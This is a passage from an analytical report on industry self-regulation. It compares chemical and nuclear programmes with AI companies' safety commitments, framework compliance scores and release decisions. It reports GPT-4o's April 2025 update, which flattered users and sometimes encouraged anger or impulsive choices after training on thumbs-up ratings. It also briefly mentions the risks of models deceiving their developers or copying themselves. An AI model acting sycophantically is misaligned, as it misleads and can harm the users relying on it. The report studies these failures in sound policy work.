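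Later research supports the pessimistic reading on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, they used factors that predict joining, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while emissions from all the plants were falling by about 4% a year.

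Members seem to have done better on accidents. Over the same years, membership prevented an estimated 0.7 to 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, with the figure depending on the statistical method. The two results may be compatible, because companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own plants and make the news, than slightly higher emissions, which cost them little and which few people notice.

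From 2005 the trade association required members to obtain third-party certification, adding the outside inspection that critics had said was missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

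These results give little reason to expect that audits will make a weak commitment effective. Certifiers mostly assess how a company manages its risks, and a well-documented system can still allow high emissions. An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI company's staff had followed its safety framework even though the framework permitted a dangerous release. Responsible Care continues today. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council's own account, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Those figures include no comparison with companies outside the programme.

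### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry also organised itself after an accident. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, utility executives had decided they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, as they later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

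Utilities committed to meeting INPO's performance objectives and to letting its teams, which included experts from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years. Utility executives filled INPO's board, so the companies under inspection could have weakened it, and some tried to. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe members challenging INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

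Nuclear industry executives had a selfish reason to strengthen self-regulation. Another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and the government against all of them, so each company's future depended on the worst operator in the country. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this predicament and judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

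INPO put pressure on utilities in several ways. Its inspectors gave their findings to the chief executive in person. At an annual meeting of chief executives, its president showed the latest rating of each company's plants, by name, so everyone could see whose plants were lagging. Ratings also affected what a utility paid the industry's collective insurer. In 2010, INPO's leaders told a US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

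World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which covered their testimony, also reports that automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in the 1980s to none at the average reactor, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. These figures come from INPO's own leadership, and they don't separate its influence from that of stricter federal regulation or the money utilities made by keeping reactors running.

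The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better illustrates what peer pressure could and couldn't do. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest of INPO's five ratings, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met the company's leaders privately in April 1986. The plant kept running throughout this period, and its rating rose by one grade that October.

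On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after receiving reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers the company had hired to improve professionalism in the control room. They had first told the company's managers, to no effect. An internal investigation later heard allegations that essentially all the control room operators had been inattentive or asleep at some time in the preceding months. Some had played video games, and witnesses described rubber band fights.

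The shutdown did not immediately change the company's leaders. INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again in September 1987, and at a meeting the next month the chief executive asked, in effect, why the inspectors were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganised. Pate then went over his head. In a letter, he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC later recorded that the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from it and other outside organisations. The response brought in new managers at every level up to chief executive.

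INPO had therefore spent more than two years warning a company that mostly ignored it, and a regulator with legal power had to stop the reactors. But INPO's evidence later helped force out the people responsible. King and Lenox emphasize this combination of INPO and a regulator when they compare INPO with Responsible Care. They report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and they cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet".

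A regulator can also rely too heavily on an arrangement like this. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a critical report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the regulator relies on the industry's inspectors and those inspectors rely on the threat of regulatory action, both may be weaker than they look. INPO has nevertheless lasted and is still adding members. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

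### The four cases compared

The table sets each case against the six conditions. Some entries are judgements, especially those about what people inside believed.

| Condition | Two-term convention | DNA moratorium and guidelines | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Mostly; Theodore Roosevelt disputed whether the terms had to be consecutive | Yes; the appeal listed the experiments to avoid | No; companies set their own targets | Yes; detailed objectives and a numerical rating |
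| Visible breach | Certain | Partial; colleagues and journals might notice | Emissions were public, but code compliance was hard to check | Visible to inspectors and peers, less so to the public |
| Cost to breach | Defeat, until voters forgave Franklin Roosevelt | Disapproval at first, then loss of NIH grants | Very little | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and the NRC |
| Long horizons | Short for the president, longer for his party | Long careers and a short pause | Long-lived plants, but a reputation shared with everyone else | Plants that run for decades |
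| Rivals who reciprocate | Yes, for over a century | Apparently | Patchy; some members let others do the work | Yes, since one accident could hurt all |
| People inside who felt bound | Jefferson did; others are harder to judge | Yes, including the organisers | Unclear | Many, but not the leaders at Peach Bottom |
| How it ended | Breach in 1940, law in 1951 | Planned end, then rules tied to funding | Still running, with outside audits | Still running, with a regulator behind it |

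The two-term convention had clear terms and a breach was easy to see, but it failed once voters stopped punishing the breach. Responsible Care had the weakest penalties of the four and the worst measured results. Restraint held up best where a government body could eventually impose a real penalty, although four cases are too few to prove that this was the reason.

AI compares best with the other fields on the number of actors. Sixteen companies backed the Seoul commitments at their launch, and fewer build frontier models. INPO had 27 members when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it, and Responsible Care had about 160. The AI developers are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room and see each other's test results. There were more biologists, but many depended on the same public funder, and no single funder has that much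 influence over AI companies. Only one person could be president at a time, so a president who stood down did not have to worry about a rival president staying on.

Commercial incentives make restraint harder in AI. A biologist who waited a few months in 1974 might lose credit for a discovery, while a developer that holds back its best model may lose the product its revenue depends on. Chemical companies could save money by neglecting pollution control, but cleaner plants rarely decided who led the market. Nuclear utilities also had large sums at stake, and Three Mile Island Alert puts Philadelphia Electric's loss from the shutdown at $58m. But regulation limited competition between utilities, so a closed reactor did not send its owner's customers to a rival, whereas an AI company's customers can switch in an afternoon. Franklin Roosevelt had no commercial reason to stay in office, but he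 ran in an emergency in which many people thought he was the safest choice. An AI developer's leaders may believe the same about themselves.

Outsiders can recognise a third term at once, but a breach by an AI developer may depend on test results that only the developer holds. A biologist who broke the moratorium could hide the experiment, but not if she wanted to publish it. The law required chemical companies to report their emissions, whereas AI developers write their own system cards. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Regular inspections might not reveal breaches either, since INPO's teams visited Peach Bottom repeatedly and apparently never learned that operators were sleeping on duty. The engineers who worked beside those operators did find out, but this had an effect only when they told someone who could shut the plant.

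## How often developers keep their voluntary commitments

Researchers have nothing like the chemical industry's emissions data for AI companies, so they rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Signatories had documented about half of what they promised the White House in 2023, and 10 of the 16 original Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Neither figure measures how often a company held back a model because of a promise.

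### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced the fullest count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 signatories: the original seven companies, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. A company earned a point if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company had considerable control over its own score.

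One indicator concerns adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under the White House commitments, public reports should include the results of such tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Anthropic had published results for Claude 3.5, so it scored one. Amazon had described how it tested its Nova models but not the results, so it scored zero. Anthropic would have earned the same point if the results had been alarming, or if its leaders had ignored them when deciding to launch.

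Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and some of the final scores still look debatable. For example, Amazon got no point for using outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find out what harm it can do) because the team found no evidence of it, but the team also wrote in its note on adversarial testing that Amazon had reported using them.

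Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in the journal's abstract. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those last two figures are based on a score of zero for Palantir, a data analysis company, but Palantir has full marks in the paper's detailed score grid. With full marks for Palantir, the average for weight security rises to 23% and ten companies score zero.

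A zero for security may only mean that a company didn't disclose its security measures, perhaps sensibly, since a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Other scores are too generous. The average for watermarking (marking AI-generated sound and images) was 92%, largely because companies that make no such content got full marks by default. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average on the score grid falls from 53% to 47%.

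Most of the 30 indicators have little to do with releasing a model. They include protecting children, training workers and supporting research on problems such as climate change. On a generous count, six are relevant to a release. The table shows how many companies earned a point on each of these, according to the score grid. The last column covers the companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

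| What the company had to show | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff red-team its models | 7 | 6 |
| Outside experts red-team its models | 8 | 4 |
| Red-teaming covers every risk on the White House list | 2 | 2 |
| It reports its safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| It reports the results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 |
| It empowers its trust and safety staff | 2 | 1 |

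The 16 companies earned 30% of the available points on these six indicators, compared with 59% on the other 24. The gap is partly due to signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not competing to build frontier models. The Forum members earned 58% of the points, and the other ten companies earned 13%. Even among the Forum members, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for every listed risk. Only Google earned the point for empowering safety staff, partly because it had built their assessments into its preparations for a launch. No indicator covers whether a company delayed or cancelled a release after a bad result, because the White House commitments included no promise to do so.

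The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the first group's high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway, a problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified in studies of treaties.

Different scorers can also reach different verdicts on the same promise. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the tracker AI Lab Watch, told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have changed its program between the two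 assessments, but the commitment's wording leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Even Stein-Perlman thought that a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

Companies have disputed some of the criticism. Stein-Perlman also said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk that the White House text names. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tests for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Meta has also claimed that publishing material about its models fulfills its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading seems strained, since the White House list has a separate commitment on public reporting.

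### The Seoul commitments

The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check, because it had a deadline and produced a document. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the signatories when the deadline arrived and concluded that they fell short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It also found strengths in the policies, for example that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. Tyler Johnston, the group's head, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and urged every signatory to follow through.

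Ten months after the deadline, 10 of the 16 original signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. On METR's count, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI had published nothing that qualified. METR counted 12 frameworks in total, including those from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original signatories.

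METR also found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development. All 12 described how the company would update its policies. The Seoul clause covers halting both deployment and development, but only six companies had both in their frameworks: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six frameworks fell short of the strongest Seoul promise on paper. METR's comparison does not cover whether the companies did what their frameworks required.

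*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) took a stricter approach, scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%. The scores measure how much a company has promised, so a high score is no evidence that it keeps its word. A company may find it easier to comply with a vague framework than with a strict one.

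The Midas Project has since begun tracking companies' conduct as well as the text of their safety policies. Its Watchtower dashboard lists policy changes and violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which discusses cases including OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the group reports that companies consistently seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. This evidence bears more directly on release than any of the scores above. But calculating a rate of compliance would also require a list of the times when companies faced the same conflict and kept their commitments.

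### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest count from that year. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, which cover 37 indicators. Each expert could choose how to weigh the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

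| Company | Overall grade | Original Seoul signatory | Published framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | No |
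| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | No |

The experts based these grades on their own idea of good practice, whether or not a company had promised to follow it, so the grades don't measure compliance. One of the six areas covers current harms, including privacy and military contracts, which have little to do with holding back a dangerous model. The institute added two indicators to that area for this edition, so a company's grade could have fallen since the previous edition even if the company tested its models just as carefully.

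The reviewers found that none of the companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The reviewers also found no procedure at xAI that required anybody to reconsider a model's release if it crossed a safety threshold.

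The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the frameworks of six companies, including these four. Such changes can make compliance figures misleading. A company can no longer break a promise it has removed, so a scorer who used only the current text might record an improvement.

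Some of the scorers have strong views about what the companies should do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, gave a dire warning about AI at a UN conference the day before the article appeared. Another, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Their views could easily affect a letter grade, which depends heavily on judgement, but they matter less for plain facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

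Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, because a developer cannot monitor a model running on other people's computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and got no response, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV. He also told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in saying so.

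Another 2026 assessment, by the Partnership on AI, covers only what companies disclose after a release. The Partnership rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest. Such reports could show outsiders that a release was a mistake, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### Why there is no compliance rate for releases

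A developer can keep nearly all of its promises and still break the most important one. Suppose it tests 20 models, publishes a system card for each and releases them all. Eighteen are well below every capability threshold, but two cross one and lack adequate safeguards. The developer has kept its promises on testing and reporting for all 20 models, but it has broken its promise to hold back a dangerous model both times that promise applied. A researcher working from its publications would probably rate its compliance highly, especially if the system cards for those two models were vague about the safeguards.

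To calculate the second rate, researchers would need to know what the tests found before each release, whether staff thought the safeguards were adequate, and what the leaders then decided. Developers hold most of that information. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company that reports little is doing little or just not disclosing what it does.

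The missing information could include cases of restraint as well as breaches. If a company shelves a model after a bad test and doesn't announce it, outsiders may never learn that the model existed, and the decision would not be counted in the company's favor in any of these studies.

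## How release decisions are made, and releases that went ahead despite safety concerns

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety advisers, a responsible officer or a committee review test results before a model is released. The advisers' influence depends on what happens when they recommend a delay and the executive disagrees.

### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that crosses the High threshold for any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

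Staff begin with automated tests, deciding in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Its members can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluation. The group considers both the scores and how far it can trust the tests.

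For a model above the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes how someone could still use the model to cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

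The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The executive can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice. The executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so an adviser who keeps recommending delay may not be reappointed. The executive also chooses the group's chair, whose decision is final within the group.

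The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. But a release doesn't need the board's approval in advance. If the board acts a week after a general release, it can withdraw the model but can't undo what people have already done with it.

| Step at OpenAI | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What OpenAI must record or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
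| Testing | Staff, who write the Capabilities Report | The advisory group can ask for more tests | Publishes the scope and results for major releases |
| Recommendation | The advisory group | The chief executive or a delegate | Records the group's decision and reasoning; employees can request a summary |
| Release | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | Publishes its reasoning for major releases, with possible redactions |
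| Board review | The committee reviews; the board can reverse | Nobody named | No stated duty to publish a reversal |

OpenAI's framework doesn't specifically require the company to tell the public when the chief executive rejects the advisory group's recommendation. A candid explanation of the release would mention the rejection, but the company could leave it out and explain only why it accepted the remaining risk. Employees are more likely to find out, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

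In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. Although this sounds stricter than the 2025 framework, the new document refers to that framework for details of who decides, and the 2025 framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk. The new document does require OpenAI to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate that judgement. An executive who overruled the advisers would therefore have to leave a written justification, which could be awkward to defend later.

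OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The advisory group's role is loosely worded, since staff "may" review their conclusions with it. Still, an early review gives the company a chance to find a problem before it has promised the model to customers.

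Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. If they went ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Neither body had to approve the release. The policy gave a safety official more formal power than OpenAI's advisers have, but that official, Jared Kaplan, was also an Anthropic founder with a stake in the company's commercial success. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

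Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required an internal governance committee to approve the safety case for a model above a capability threshold before general availability. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On paper, the committee could therefore block a general release. But its members worked for Google, and outsiders could not easily tell who was accountable for a bad decision. The rule also left room for Google to release a model earlier by calling the release something other than general availability.

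### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to review such uses first, but it hadn't reviewed this one. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had tested an early version.

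Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later described the incident under oath. She joined the company in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded her team, which worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. She testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she arrived but became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

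Campbell was a witness in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023. Tasha McCauley, a board member at the time, testified about concerns that Altman did not tell the board enough for the company's unusual structure to work. For example, independent directors did not learn that Microsoft had skipped the safety review until an employee mentioned it after a board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman.

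According to Hagey, Altman also told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the joint safety board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that idea. In recorded testimony played at the trial, Murati complained more broadly that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

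The testimony is useful because it was given under oath, but the trial was a poor setting for judging safety decisions. Musk owns a rival developer, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers used accounts from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that she accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the outcome doesn't show whether the account of the India test is accurate.

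Microsoft seems to have made the decision to start the test, although public accounts don't identify the person responsible. It was preparing a new Bing to compete with Google, which suggests a commercial reason for moving quickly but doesn't prove that this was why it skipped the review. The test came before the White House commitments of July 2023, so the companies broke an internal rule rather than a public promise. Because Microsoft already had the model, it could release it to users before the safety board heard about it, when the board could no longer reject the release.

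### The compressed testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. By then OpenAI had made its White House commitments and published an early version of its Preparedness Framework.

That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date in advance and that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An anonymous member of the testing team told the Post that the tests were sufficient but the schedule was too tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

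The Wall Street Journal gave a more critical account in September, reporting that safety staff had nine days, worked very long hours and had no time to check their results properly. Executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. According to the Journal's sources, the first results suggested that the model was safe enough, but an analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. Staff told senior executives and worked on a fix.

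OpenAI's published results are more reassuring. In the system card it released in August, almost three months after the launch, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories it tracked. Its framework at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI released a model its own rules prohibited, but it does suggest that staff had too little time to be confident in their assessment.

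Shorter safety tests also became more common. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 and thought it had struck "a good balance". The Financial Times reported the same month that testers who once had months with a model now sometimes had only days. One person who tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A one-week test would not reliably have found them.

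OpenAI could argue that it now has better automated tests, which is the reason its 2025 framework gives for changing its methods. The company releases improved models more often and wants tests that can keep up. Automation helps when staff repeat a known test on a slightly better model, but it is less useful for discovering a danger that nobody thought to test for, which was the problem in the next case.

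### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, agree with them too readily, and sometimes encourage anger or impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*. Within about a week, OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, including an unusually frank description of how it decided to launch the update.

OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on the standard automated evaluations and in *A/B tests*, in which a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their reactions. But some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch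 checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression.

OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective concerns and the positive results. It says it launched the model because users seemed to like it, and that this was the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who received this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which is a clear commercial advantage. OpenAI's own accounts don't identify the executive who approved the launch.

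The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, after users complained. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when it could not measure those problems precisely and user metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add evaluations for sycophancy.

The Preparedness Framework probably had little bearing on the decision. Its second version appeared on 15 April, ten days before the rollout was complete. It applies to an update only if the update could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, because it no longer thought this risk fitted the framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Flattery falls far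 short of that definition. A developer can therefore follow its safety framework fully and still release a model that its own testers have doubts about.

Agreeable chatbots have since become a legal problem for OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on users, including claims that it encouraged paranoia. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the chatbot. These lawsuits cover much more than an update that was live for a few days, but they show that a company can face legal action over harm to users long after its daily visits increase.

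### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers, and within days to users of its free chatbot. It didn't publish a model card, the kind of report it had promised the White House, until 16 April.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. She also described Google's faster release schedule as part of an effort to keep up with the industry. No public account identifies who decided to release the model without a card.

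Google's label for the model matters less than who could use it. Paying subscribers had access from the first day, so this was already a general release. A user who asked Gemini for medical advice in March was exposed to the same faults whether Google called the model experimental or finished.

Outside researchers complained that the six-page model card published in April contained too little safety information. Google later published a fuller technical report showing that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, though not the capability threshold itself. Nothing in the report suggests that Google should have withheld the model under its framework, but security staff at other companies could have used the warning in March.

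In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The dispute is hard to settle because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for the report. The Gemini 2.5 Pro release is weaker evidence of disregard for safety than the GPT-4o cases, because no staff member is known to have objected to it. But Google did not publish the evidence on time, so outsiders could not judge whether the release was sensible.

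### How pressure works without an open override

None of the public accounts of these four releases describes an executive rejecting a formal recommendation to hold a model back. Microsoft started the India test before the safety board could make a recommendation. The GPT-4o testers finished in time for the launch, and the testers who disliked the 2025 update based their view on an impression rather than a failed test. Executives rarely need to overrule safety staff when the schedule and the rules about what counts as evidence already favor a release.

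#### Launch dates

Once a company has fixed a launch date, any delay in training the model shortens the time for testing, because testing comes last. Staff can drop some tests, run others less thoroughly, or tell executives that the launch must wait. Telling executives to wait is much harder after the company has booked a venue and told customers.

A third illustration, again with invented figures, shows why a clean result from a hurried test is worth less. Let q be the chance, before testing, that a model is above a dangerous threshold, and d the chance that the tests detect this if it is. Assume that a model below the threshold always passes. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is:

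q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. If a full set of tests would detect 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If hurried tests detect only 50%, the chance is 11.1%, more than four times as high. Executives may read "passed" in both cases, so they also need to know how long staff had to test the model and what they left out. OpenAI's framework calls for observations that affect how readers should interpret the results, which can include this information, but staff have to be willing to write that they ran out of time.

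Involving safety staff earlier could reduce the problem. In a July 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a much earlier say in product design and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The arrangement could also weaken safety staff, because their manager is now also responsible for research progress. It will probably help with problems that engineers can fix before the deadline and help less with those that require a delay.

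#### Measurable revenue and uncertain harm

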